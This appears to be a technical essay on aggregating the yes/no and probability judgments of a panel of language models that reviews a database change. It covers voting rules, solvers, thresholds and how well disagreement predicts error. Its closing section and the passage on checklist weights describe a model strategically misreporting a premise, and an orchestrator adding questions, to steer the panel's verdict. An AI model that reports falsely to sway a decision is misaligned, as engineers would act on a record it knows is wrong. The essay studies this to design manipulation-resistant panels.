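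Any one of these measures would be hard to defend as the neutral choice for every panel. Duddy and Piggins's measure makes sense if a model's answer on R carries no information beyond its answers on P and Q. But if a model might reject R because it has detected a danger the policy omits, its answer on R deserves some weight of its own.

### Weights and repeated questions

A designer can make some questions count more than others. In the running example, equal weights produce a tie. Doubling the weight of R makes refusal win, with a total distance from the votes of 5 against 6 for approval. Doubling the weights of P and Q instead makes approval win, with a distance of 6 against 7 for refusal.

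| Record | Equal weights | R counts twice | P and Q count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's: apply the change | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A's: can't be undone | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| B's: not tested | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| "No" to everything | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A team can change these weights without noticing, and this can change the system's decision even if every model's judgments stay the same. Suppose someone adds the question "May the deployment agent run this change?", which has the same answer as R under the policy. Every vote on R now counts twice, and the system refuses. If someone instead adds reworded versions of P and Q, the system approves.

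An orchestrator that writes the checklist could use this to steer the outcome. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) shows that controlling the outcome by adding or deleting questions is computationally hard in general. That gives little protection to a short checklist, because an orchestrator that can predict the votes could try several versions. A team should fix the questions and weights in advance, remove duplicates, and test whether small changes in the weights reverse the decision, which would mean that the votes alone don't determine it.

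Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, study the weight on the conclusion systematically. They give each premise a weight of 1 and the conclusion a weight of *t*. With *t* = 0 the rule makes the same decisions as premise voting, with *t* = 1 it is ordinary merging, and as *t* grows without limit it approaches conclusion voting. It approves a change when, for every premise,

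(votes for the premise − votes against it) + *t* × (votes for R − votes against R) > 0.

Suppose a change meets both requirements, and each member of a large panel judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, independently. The share of members voting yes approaches *p* for each premise and *p*² for R, so ordinary merging approves the change if *p* + *p*² > 1. This requires *p* to be above 61.8%, compared with 50% for premise voting and 70.7% for conclusion voting. With ten requirements, the threshold is about 84% for merging and 93% for conclusion voting.

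Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the conclusion a low weight unless the group is small and its members are barely competent. In a test with 11 voters who were each 70% accurate, this recommendation held even when a wrongful approval was counted as twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. Wrongly approving a change that could destroy customer records could be far more than twice as bad as wrongly refusing it, so this test doesn't settle which weight is safe.

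In Pigozzi and Hartmann's simulations with three voters, merging found the right complete record more often than premise voting did, but only because a right record that tied for first place counted as a success. If three voters are 80% accurate and each requirement is met half the time, that scoring method gives merging 81.5% and premise voting 80.3%. Breaking ties at random lowers merging to 79.1%.

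Weights are unavoidable when the answers are numbers in different units. Dietrich and List define distance-based rules for such estimates too, but someone still has to decide how a difference of one million workers compares with a difference of €100 billion in GDP. A program that may choose only among the three forecasts in their GDP example will find forecaster 1 closest to the others if it adds the differences in the units of the earlier table, largely because the GDP figures are the biggest numbers. Forecaster 3 is closest if the program uses logarithms to compare ratios instead.

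### Handing the search to a solver

*Weighted MaxSAT* lets a solver handle logical conditions that can't all be met. Each condition is either *hard*, meaning that the solution must satisfy it, or *soft*, meaning that breaking it adds a penalty. The solver finds a solution with the lowest total penalty.

Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2023), in *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation*, give an exact translation of distance-based merging into this form. For the database checklist, the policy becomes three hard conditions:

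- not-R or P
- not-R or Q
- not-P or not-Q or R

Each model's answers become soft conditions, each with a penalty of 1 if violated. Conati and colleagues show that the program can replace these with one soft condition per question, which requires the majority answer and has a penalty equal to the winning margin. In the standing example, the soft conditions are P, Q and not-R, each with a penalty of 1. The hard conditions rule out satisfying all three, so the lowest possible total penalty is 1, and three records achieve it.

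The penalties can also reflect confidence. Suppose the models in the standing example give the same answers as before, with these confidence levels.

| | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes, 0.70 | no, 0.95 | no, 0.95 |
| Model B | no, 0.60 | yes, 0.70 | no, 0.60 |
| Model C | yes, 0.80 | yes, 0.70 | yes, 0.60 |

If the program uses these numbers as penalties, the total penalty is 2.60 for A's record, 3.05 for B's, 3.10 for C's and 3.50 for "no" to everything. The system refuses the change because A's confidence that it can't be undone is very high.

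However, A's certainty about Q counts twice, since it is also A's reason for rejecting R. If the program drops the soft conditions on R, C's record has a penalty of 1.55 and A's has a penalty of 2.00, so the system approves. The result also depends on the scale. With the logarithmic weights described earlier for models with independent errors, A's 95% on Q outweighs the two opposing votes of 70%, and the system refuses even without counting R. Confidence scores can break the tie, but a designer has to justify the scale and check that 95% confidence means the same thing for each model.

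This approach works even when a model's answers are incomplete or inconsistent. A model that doesn't answer a question adds no soft condition for it. A model that accepts P and Q but rejects R still contributes three votes, although the method can't choose that combination because it is inconsistent.

### How hard the search is

Endriss, de Haan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (2020) that determining the result of this rule is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, an efficient algorithm could solve the problem if it could make a small number of calls to a machine that instantly solved any NP problem. Computer scientists don't expect to find a method that is fast on every large agenda. Using Duddy and Piggins's measure makes the problem harder, moving it one level up the polynomial hierarchy.

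Like the test for safe checklists, finding the closest consistent set is easy when the checklist is short, because ten questions allow at most 1,024 complete records. Thirty questions can allow more than a billion, so a checklist that long needs a solver or a way to split it into parts that no constraint connects. Adding models takes little extra computation, because the program uses only the totals after counting the votes.

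Scoring every record also reveals ties, whereas a solver may return just one of the best solutions. Conati and colleagues' method can check for ties by finding the lowest penalty, then solving the problem again with a particular answer as a hard condition. If the penalty doesn't rise, at least one of the best records contains that answer. In the standing example, requiring R and requiring not-R both give a penalty of 1, so the decision depends on the tie-break.

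Conati and colleagues report that their solvers handle much larger problems than an earlier general-purpose method, and they extend this result in *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (2024). The entry for *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* in the Guide to Experiments in COMSOC lists tests of the rule with 5 to 100 candidates and 1,000 voters. Ranking 100 candidates involves 4,950 pairwise questions, far more than a typical policy checklist contains. The *average-voter rule* is an alternative that needs less computation. It considers only the records that the models submitted and picks the one closest to the rest.

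### Repairing one model's answers

Most work that applies these tools to language models repairs the answers of a single model. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's answers and used a MaxSAT solver to reverse some that clashed with the others. More recently, *LogicVault* translates each of a model's responses into formal logic and checks it against the model's earlier answers. If it finds a contradiction, it sends the conflicting statements back to the model for repair.

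*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) measured how well such repair works. Its benchmark has 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling, access control and diagnosis, with 2,450 groups of related questions. For each question, a model had to decide whether the case file implied a statement, contradicted it or left it unknown.

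The system translates each answer into a logical commitment and uses a solver to check whether all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of commitments that conflict, and the model tries to revise its latest answer or, if necessary, some earlier ones. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown". The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1.

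| Method | Correct answers | Question groups with consistent answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 samples on each question | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check without repair | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check with repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Taking a majority of 20 samples gave the most accurate answers but left more than a third of the groups inconsistent. Checking and repair took less time and removed most of the contradictions. The other four models in the main test showed the same pattern, with consistency rising from 46–55% to 88–92%.

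These models are behind the current frontier, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often before repair. The gain in consistency is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the repair procedure directly targets consistency. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on individual questions rose by only five percentage points. Salla and colleagues also describe the answer key inconsistently. In one place they say that solvers verified every label, but elsewhere they say that they verified a sample of 50 cases and relied on human annotators for the rest.

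*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes another weakness of consistency scores. Its measure finds a contradiction only if the probabilities a model assigns to a statement and its negation add up to more than 1, so a model that assigns both a low probability gets a perfect score without saying anything useful. Answering "unknown" to everything would also be perfectly consistent in Salla and colleagues' test. They report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17% to 19%, so extra caution doesn't explain their result.

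Their repair procedure gives first priority to withdrawing as few earlier answers as possible and second priority to keeping the latest one, so its result can depend on the order of the questions. Unlike distance-based merging, it doesn't count votes.

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* is closer to the merging rule. It describes a decoder that takes one model's candidate answers, each with a preference score, and uses weighted MaxSAT to find the consistent set with the highest total score. The decoder also produces a certificate that another program can use to check that the set satisfies the constraints and, optionally, that no other permitted set scores higher. The *coherence gap* is the amount of preference, on a logarithmic scale, that the decoder gives up to achieve consistency.

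In the earlier example of a model that contradicts itself, the model gives P and Q a probability of 0.7 each and R a probability of 0.49, so its most probable answers are P, Q and not-R. If the decoder uses the logarithms of these probabilities as scores, the best consistent set is P, Q and R. Only the answer on R changes, which lowers the total score by only ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. However, the system would now approve a change that, according to the model's probabilities, is slightly more likely than not to fail a requirement, and the certificate would still be valid.

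### From one model to a panel

The same MaxSAT program can merge a panel if the designer enters every model's answers as soft conditions. The repair studies show that solvers can make one model's answers consistent. They don't test merging answers from several models, so they don't show whether distance-based merging is more accurate than premise voting or an orchestrator.

In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak study several reasoners, but with probabilities instead of yes/no answers and in formal scenarios without actual language models. In one scenario, an agent with outdated information can't distinguish three of four possible situations. Repeated updates bring its beliefs very close to the best approximation it can represent, but they still differ from the better-informed target. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that such an agent needs better information,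 not more pressure to agree.

The same point applies to a panel whose models have seen different files. If only A has read the rollback script, its vote against Q may deserve more attention than two votes from models that assumed a script existed. Hamming distance counts disagreements regardless of the evidence behind each vote, so a program should give each model the files it is missing and collect the answers again before merging them.

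### When the constraints are wrong

A solver's result is only as good as the constraints a language model writes for it, as with VERDICT, the clinical-trial system described earlier. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) describes another such system, in which a model turns a problem in ordinary language into code with hard and soft constraints. A solver finds the best solution, and the system verifies it separately.

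Suppose the model misreads the database policy and writes that a change may be applied if it was tested *or* can be undone. In the standing example, this rule no longer permits A's and B's records. C's record still has a total distance of 4, and every other permitted record totals 5, so the tie disappears and the system approves the change. Nothing in the solver's output would suggest an error.

A wrong constraint can overturn even a unanimous and correct panel. Suppose all three models judge that the change was tested, can't be undone and may not be applied, but this shared record violates the mistaken policy. Two permitted records are tied for closest, each at a total distance of 3. One wrongly marks the change as untested, and the other approves it even though every model judged it to be irreversible.

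An omitted constraint causes the opposite problem. If the model leaves out the constraint that P and Q together require R, the solver treats "yes, yes, no" as consistent and returns the original contradiction. Constraints that contradict one another are easier to catch, because no record can satisfy them and the solver reports failure.

Translation errors can affect the answers as well as the policy. In a sample of 100 cases, Salla and colleagues found that their system translated about 93% of answers into the right logical commitments. The failures they examined led the system to answer "unknown", which is safer than wrongly certifying that the answers are consistent. A program that writes to a database should likewise stop when a translation fails.

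A team can catch many of these errors before it runs the solver on real votes. For the three-question checklist, an engineer can read all eight combinations of answers and confirm that the constraints permit exactly the right four. For a longer checklist, the engineer can test known cases, including some that the policy should forbid. At run time, the program should also check each model's original answers against the constraints. If one model's answers violate them, that model may have reasoned badly, but if most models' answers do, an engineer should check the constraints before the solver changes any answers.

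## Leaving questions open or answering in probabilities

Distance-based merging answers every question, even when it must break a tie between possible records. A program can instead leave a question open when the models are too divided, which gives up completeness, or it can report probabilities in place of yes/no verdicts.

### How large a majority is enough

List and Pettit call the first approach the special-support strategy, because the panel accepts an answer only if unusually many models support it. They report a theorem of List's that if a checklist has *k* questions and the panel accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the models give it, the accepted answers are always consistent. The rule also satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity.

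The proof works by counting dissenters. Suppose *n* models vote and the panel accepts an answer to all *k* questions. Each answer has more than *n*(*k* − 1)/*k* supporters, so fewer than *n*/*k* models dissent from it. Even if no model dissents twice, fewer than *n* models dissent from at least one answer. At least one model therefore accepts all *k* answers, and since that model is consistent, the answers are too. The same argument holds if the panel accepts fewer than *k* answers, because the upper bound on the number of dissenters is then lower.

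Any threshold above two thirds works for the database checklist. Exactly two thirds isn't enough, since P, Q and not-R each have that much support in the standing example. Longer checklists need a higher threshold. Pettit once pointed out that 70% majorities can't support P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" together. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, replied that 70% fails as soon as there is another premise. Suppose the policy also requires that a change leak no records. Four consistent models could each reject a different one of the claims "tested", "can be undone", "leaks nothing" and "may not be applied". Each claim would then have 75% support, but they can't all be true.

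Counting the questions can overstate the threshold, however. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that the threshold depends on the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. A panel that reviews ten unrelated database changes answers 30 questions, but no minimal inconsistent set has more than three members, so the panel needs more than two thirds to agree rather than more than 29/30. A single change with ten requirements needs more than 10/11, because the ten requirements and the denial of the conclusion form a minimal inconsistent set of eleven. A panel of eleven or fewer models would therefore have to be unanimous.

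### Accepting the premises and not the conclusion

Consistent answers may still not be deductively closed. In a panel of nine, "more than two thirds" means at least seven. Suppose five models accept both P and Q, two accept only P and two accept only Q. P and Q pass with seven votes each, but R has only five. The panel accepts that the change was tested and can be undone but leaves open whether it may be applied, although under the policy those two answers imply that it may.

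Dietrich and List prove that, if every answer needs the same number of votes, only unanimity guarantees closure on a checklist like this one. Unanimity works because, if every model accepts the premises, every model also accepts what follows from them.

List and Pettit's remedy is to add to the record whatever the accepted answers imply. The record stays consistent, because the consequences of a consistent set can't contradict it. But the rule no longer satisfies systematicity, since R now passes with five votes when it would otherwise need seven. In a panel of seven, where the threshold is five, R could pass this way with only three votes.

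### The price in unanswered questions

With three models, any threshold above two thirds means unanimity. If each model is 80% accurate on a premise and the errors are independent, all three agree with probability

0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52,

so the panel leaves nearly half of all premises open. Only 1.5% of the answers it does give are wrong. With nine models and a threshold of seven, it settles a premise 74% of the time, and about one answer in 2,350 is wrong.

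The table gives the results for whole changes. It assumes that the program adds what the accepted answers imply.

| | Three models, all must agree | Nine models, seven must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes approved | 26.2% | 54.5% |
| Sound changes refused | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Sound changes left open | 69.1% | 44.2% |
| Changes with one fault approved | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Changes with one fault refused | 59.3% | 83.7% |
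| Changes with one fault left open | 40.3% | 16.3% |

Without the inference step, the panel of nine would approve only 31.4% of sound changes, because in another 23% of cases it would accept both premises and leave R open.

Adding models helps only if each model's accuracy exceeds the threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, a very large panel settles almost every premise if its models are 80% accurate, but almost none if they are 65% accurate. With ten requirements and a threshold above 10/11, even 90% accuracy is too low.

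These rules also let a few models, or a single one in a panel of three, block an answer.

### When "no decision" is a decision

List and Pettit think leaving questions open would seldom be harmless, because a group that acts only on broad agreement would usually get nothing done and would be in "a state of suspended animation".

Leaving a question open usually still has a practical effect, because the database is either changed or left as it is. An open question has the same effect as a refusal if the deployment agent applies only the changes that the panel has approved, and the same effect as an approval if the agent applies every change that the panel hasn't rejected. One of these settings is in force even if the team never chose between them. Waiting can also be risky. If the change would fix a security hole, the system stays vulnerable while R is left open.

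When the panel leaves a question open, the program should hold the change by default and log the question as open, so that nobody later mistakes the default for the panel's answer. If the program recorded "no" instead, a unanimity threshold would amount to the veto rule, which can violate the policy once the checklist includes the question about backups.

A team can also set the thresholds so that the question about action never stays open. Dietrich and List let each answer have its own threshold and prove that the result is always consistent exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set, the thresholds of its members add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of models and *k* is the size of the set. With three models, the thresholds for P, Q and not-R must therefore total more than six. If "tested" and "can be undone" need three votes each and every other answer needs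 two, the total is eight, and the other minimal inconsistent sets also meet the condition.

The system now always adopts the majority's answer to R. In the running example, the panel refuses the change and leaves P and Q open. Conclusion voting makes the same decision, and the system avoids the invented reason that a fixed order of questions would produce. An engineer who reads the log learns that the panel did not agree on a fault, and can check both the tests and the rollback script. The system again gives up equal treatment of propositions, and it lets through the same 6.9% of changes with one fault as conclusion voting does.

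### How well disagreement predicts error

Sending open questions to a person is useful only if the models disagree when they are likely to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this with four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question alone. The table shows how many questions the panel would send to a person under two thresholds, and how many of its remaining answers were wrong.

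| Questions | Wrong if the panel answers everything | All four must agree: passed on | All four must agree: wrong | Three must agree: passed on | Three must agree: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.7% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 4.4% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 26.6% | 46.6% | 7.5% | 28.2% | 11.2% |
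| Graduate science (GPQA) | 63.1% | 86.9% | 23.1% | 68.7% | 30.6% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.2% | 52.0% | 29.8% | 22.3% | 44.1% |

Abstention works well on competition mathematics, where passing on 15% of the problems cuts the error rate by nearly 90%. On graduate science, the panel passes on most of the questions and is still wrong on almost a quarter of the rest. Strict grading explains part of this. Liu checked the six science questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in a different format, and in a third case the models gave a quantity per mole while the answer key gave it per gram. The other three look like real shared mistakes, such as all four models linking an absorption line to its most familiar astronomical source.

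Agreement also helped predict whether code was correct. When the four models' programs behaved identically on a set of test inputs, the chosen program passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the programs behaved differently.

When models leave a question open, a system can consult more models before asking a person. Liu ran two cheap models on every problem and called in the full panel only when they disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.1 to 3.4 calls per problem instead of four. The two models disagreed on 3% of the school mathematics problems and 70% of the science questions, so a team can't budget for escalation without knowing how hard its questions are.

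Unanimity is much weaker evidence when models share errors. In the earlier illustration, shared errors raise the proportion of premises on which the three models are unanimous from 52% to 71%, but they also raise the proportion of unanimous answers that are wrong from 1.5% to about 12%.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found a similar rate in practice. They sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, all eight agreed 29% of the time, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong. No voting threshold can catch these errors, because even a rule requiring unanimity would accept them.

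ProbeGuard tests a unanimous answer by searching for documents that contradict it, showing them to the model and asking again. On three sets of questions, the majority answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time when it was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the time when it was right. The evidence mattered more than the challenge, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents changed none of 746 unanimous votes. ProbeGuard also checks whether the eight samples' explanations support one another, on the theory that samples that share a mistake will each justify it differently.

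Wang and colleagues then used questions with known answers to choose a cutoff that would, with high confidence, keep the error rate below 15%. ProbeGuard answered 55% of the unanimous exam questions, with 9.0% wrong, and would refer the rest to a clinician. Withholding almost half the answers thus lowered the error rate only modestly, from 13.4%, and most of the wrong agreements persisted despite the contrary evidence. With more exam questions to calibrate on, it could answer 89% under the same 15% limit. The guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the ones used for calibration.

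Whether to escalate a case also depends on how accurate the human reviewer is likely to be. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) covers systems that decide whether an event happened so that a betting market can pay out. It recommends passing a case to a human arbitrator when the system's confidence is lower than the arbitrator's expected accuracy, and it warns that showing the arbitrator the models' reasoning may not improve the ruling. The confidence levels and the pattern of disagreement may be more useful. For the database change, the engineer should therefore see each model's vote on each question, not just a summary of the arguments.

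### Averaging probabilities

A panel can avoid both gaps and contradictions by reporting probabilities. A model's probabilities are *coherent* if they could come from a single distribution over the situations the policy permits. Here are coherent probabilities for three models that lean the same way as A, B and C in the standing example.

| Permitted situation (P, Q, R) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
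|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| yes, no, no | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| no, yes, no | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| no, no, no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each model's column adds up to 1, so the column of averages does too. It also contains no negative numbers and gives zero probability to any situation that the policy forbids, so it is a coherent distribution. A weighted average is also coherent if the weights are positive, add up to 1 and stay the same for every question.

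A proposition's probability is the sum of the rows in which it is true. The average probabilities are 0.70 for both P and Q and 0.45 for R. Averaging the models' probabilities for each proposition separately gives the same three numbers. Averaging therefore satisfies independence, and with equal weights it treats all the models alike. It avoids the theorem's impossibility result only because its output no longer has to be yes or no.

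The program must average the models' probabilities for R directly instead of computing R from the averages for P and Q. Suppose one model gives each premise 0.9, another gives each 0.5, and both treat the premises as independent. Their probabilities for R are then 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. Multiplying the average premise probabilities instead gives 0.49. This difference has the same cause as the gap in the GDP forecasts, and here it moves R from above one half to below it.

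The average can be coherent and still be a poor estimate. If three models each reach 80% from separate evidence, the combined evidence may justify much more than 80%, but the average is still 80%. Averaging also treats ignorance as informed opinion. Kostka and Chudziak describe three agents assessing a therapy: one reads current trial registers, one relies on two-year-old training data and one has only a database of drug interactions. Averaging their views into one distribution hides the fact that the second agent couldn't have known about recent results.

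### Cutoffs and the lottery paradox

The contradiction returns when the program converts the averages into verdicts. A cutoff of 0.5 turns the averages 0.70, 0.70 and 0.45 into "tested", "can be undone" and "may not be applied".

A higher cutoff helps prevent inconsistency in the same way as a larger majority. If three propositions each have a probability above two thirds, their chances of being false add up to less than 1, so there is some chance that all three are true, which means they are consistent. With a cutoff of two thirds, the program accepts P and Q but leaves R open, so the set of propositions it accepts is again not deductively closed.

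Philosophers know this problem as the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99% likely will accept that each ticket will lose and also that one ticket will win. With a higher cutoff, a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that the two problems share a structure. If we treat each model as a possible state of the world, and the share of models that accept a proposition as its probability, the running example becomes a lottery with three tickets, A, B and C. Only B rejects P, so P amounts to "B loses". Likewise, Q amounts to "A loses", and not-R to "C loses". Each of these propositions is two-thirds likely, but they can't all be true, because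 one ticket has to win.

The comparison leads Douven and Romeijn to an impossibility result that doesn't require independence. They consider rules that accept whatever a majority supports unless other majority judgments count against it. They show that no such exception works if it can be stated in purely formal terms, without reference to what particular propositions mean, and if the panel also accepts the conjunction of any propositions it accepts.

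1. Suppose the rule accepts P, which A and C support and B rejects.
2. Swapping B with A turns P's supporters into B and C, who are the supporters of Q. In formal terms Q is just like P, so the rule must accept Q.
3. Swapping B with C turns P's supporters into A and B, who are the supporters of not-R. The rule must accept not-R as well.
4. No model supports all three, and their conjunction is a contradiction, which the panel now has to accept.

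On this profile, a rule of this kind can safely accept only what every model accepts, and the models agree on nothing specific about the change. Premise voting avoids this limit because it treats P and Q differently from not-R, based on their roles in the policy. The result is therefore a reason to design systems that use the content of the questions rather than to look for a cleverer way to count votes.

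A program can often store the three probabilities instead of reaching verdicts on the premises, and apply a cutoff only to R, just before it acts. If a wrongful approval is *c* times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, it should apply the change only when R's probability exceeds *c*/(*c* + 1), which is 0.80 when *c* is 4 and about 0.97 when *c* is 36. R's probability of 0.45 is well below both cutoffs, so the program refuses the change. The log then contains 0.70, 0.70, 0.45 and a refusal, which are consistent with one another.

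### Whether models' probabilities are coherent

This design assumes that each model's probabilities are coherent, but recent tests suggest that they often aren't. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a model. For example, if a model gives a 70% chance that a change was tested and a 40% chance that it wasn't, and will bet at those odds, someone can sell it both bets for €1.10 and pay out only €1, whatever the truth. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for forecasts about events based on stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which adding irrelevant details could increase tenfold. Incoherence also grew when the events had richer logical connections, so a checklist with many linked questions is a hard case.

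Current models do obey some simple rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. On English questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. All five did much worse on a test of whether their probabilities move steadily in one direction as a cause gets stronger. The probabilities reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases.

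The way a program obtains its probabilities also affects how consistent they are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a claim and its negation were from adding up to 1. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. Jev, a system that produces probabilities directly, had a gap of 0.064. But Jev's answers tended to lean towards yes for whatever single statement it was asked about, so its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options added up to about 1.14.

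Averaging cancels such errors only if they point in different directions. If every model overstates the probability of whatever it is asked about, the average will too. One fix is to ask each model for a weight on each of the four permitted situations, divide the weights by their total, and then, for each of P, Q and R, add up the weights of the situations in which it is true. The resulting probabilities are always coherent, although they may still be wrong.

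That fix also discards evidence that an answer may be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models followed the law of total probability. Under this law, the probabilities that a change has been tested, that it is safe if tested and that it is safe if untested determine the overall probability that it is safe. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. A program could therefore collect the separate probabilities first, refer badly incoherent cases to an engineer and average the rest.

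### Keeping every majority verdict

Instead of leaving questions open, a panel could keep all its majority verdicts and tolerate the conflict. List and Pettit consider two versions of this and reject both as too irrational to guide action. In one version, the panel also accepts everything that follows from those verdicts. In the running example, the majority accepts P, Q and not-R. P and Q imply R, P and not-R imply not-Q, and Q and not-R imply not-P. The panel therefore accepts all three propositions and their negations, so it both permits and forbids the change.

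In the other version, the panel keeps P, Q and not-R and draws no conclusions from them. No proposition then appears alongside its own negation, but only because nobody has applied the policy. If the panel instead records P and Q and leaves R open, a reader who applies the policy infers R without contradicting the record.

List later defended a weaker standard. He calls a set of beliefs *k-consistent* if no *k* or fewer of them conflict, because he considers a conflict among 1,589 beliefs much less blatant than one between two. A threshold above two thirds guarantees 3-consistency on a checklist of any length, even if the models' own answers are only 3-consistent. That may be good enough for a large log whose readers look up a few entries at a time, but it helps little with a change that has ten requirements. Suppose eleven models vote on eleven entries, the ten requirements and the refusal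 of the change, and each model rejects a different entry. Every entry then passes with ten votes. Any ten of the entries are compatible, but all eleven together are not, and a deployment agent that checks every requirement and then looks up the verdict reads all eleven.

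## What one faulty or dishonest model can change

So far, each model has reported what it judges to be true. A model might instead give a false answer to produce a panel verdict that serves its goals. In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) note that false reporting is not a concern when merging simple databases, which have no stake in the result. They expect it to matter more for artificial agents with goals than for people, because such agents can better work out what a false report would achieve.

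### When a false answer pays

Dietrich and List (2026) say that a judge can *manipulate* the panel's answer to a question if honest reporting gives an answer that differs from the judge's own, and the judge could move the panel's answer towards their own by making a false report while everyone else's reports stay the same. The false report may concern a different question.

When a team averages its models' scores, one model can gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose three models give a database change safety scores of 45, 55 and 70, and the team approves any change with a combined score of at least 60. The average is about 57, so the team rejects the change. If the third model reports 100 instead of 70, the average rises to about 67 and the team approves it. The median is 55 in both cases, so a team that used the median would reject the change either way.

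Dietrich and List prove in their Theorem 2 that a rule which accepts every profile and can't be manipulated must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. They had already proved a version for yes/no questions in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007).

1. Suppose independence fails on R. Then there are two profiles in which every judge gives the same answer on R, but the panel's verdicts on R differ.
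2. Turn the first profile into the second by replacing one judge's answers at a time. At some step the verdict on R flips.
3. The judge replaced at that step gives the same answer on R before and after, so one of the two verdicts matches that answer and the other doesn't. If the judge's honest answers lead to the verdict that doesn't match, submitting the other set gets the one that does.

Monotonicity matters for a simpler reason. If extra support for R could defeat R, an opponent could gain by pretending to support it.

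Together with their earlier impossibility result, this gives Theorem 3. When three or more issues constrain one another, no rule can simultaneously resist manipulation, accept every profile, always give consistent answers, treat judges alike and satisfy pairwise neutrality. Dietrich and List compare it to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which reaches a similar conclusion about elections with three or more candidates.

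The veto rule escapes the impossibility result on the three-question checklist because it favours "no" over "yes". Under this rule, no model can gain by lying, but any single model can block any change. A rule can therefore resist manipulation without limiting the damage that one faulty or dishonest model can do.

### A false report about the tests

In the running example, premise voting approves the change, although model A opposes it. If A reports that the change was untested, only C still accepts P, so P fails and the system refuses the change.

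| | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own view | yes | no | no |
| Record if A is honest | yes | yes | yes |
| Record if A reports "untested" | no | yes | no |

Whether A gains by lying depends on which answers it values. The false report wins the decision but puts a claim on record that A knows to be wrong. Whether or not A lies, the record matches its view on one question out of three. Lying therefore helps a judge that values only the decision, hurts one that values only the reasons, and makes no difference to one that values all three answers equally.

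Dietrich and List therefore separate the *opportunity* to manipulate, which depends only on the rule, from the *incentive*, which also depends on the judge's aims. A rule is *strategy-proof* for judges with certain aims if no such judge can do better by lying. Premise voting is strategy-proof for judges that care only about the premises but not for judges that care only about the conclusion. Conclusion voting is strategy-proof for both.

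If every judge cares only about the conclusion, an opponent of the change never does worse by rejecting both premises, and a supporter never does worse by accepting both. If all the judges vote this way, premise voting reaches the same decision as conclusion voting. In the standing example, A and B then reject both premises, and the record lists the change as untested and irreversible, although majorities privately believe the opposite on each point. An engineer who trusts that record will repeat sound tests and rewrite a working script.

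In their 2026 article, Dietrich and List observe that a judge may not know enough about others' votes to exploit an opportunity. This lack of information offers little protection here, because an opponent can reject both premises without knowing how anyone else will vote.

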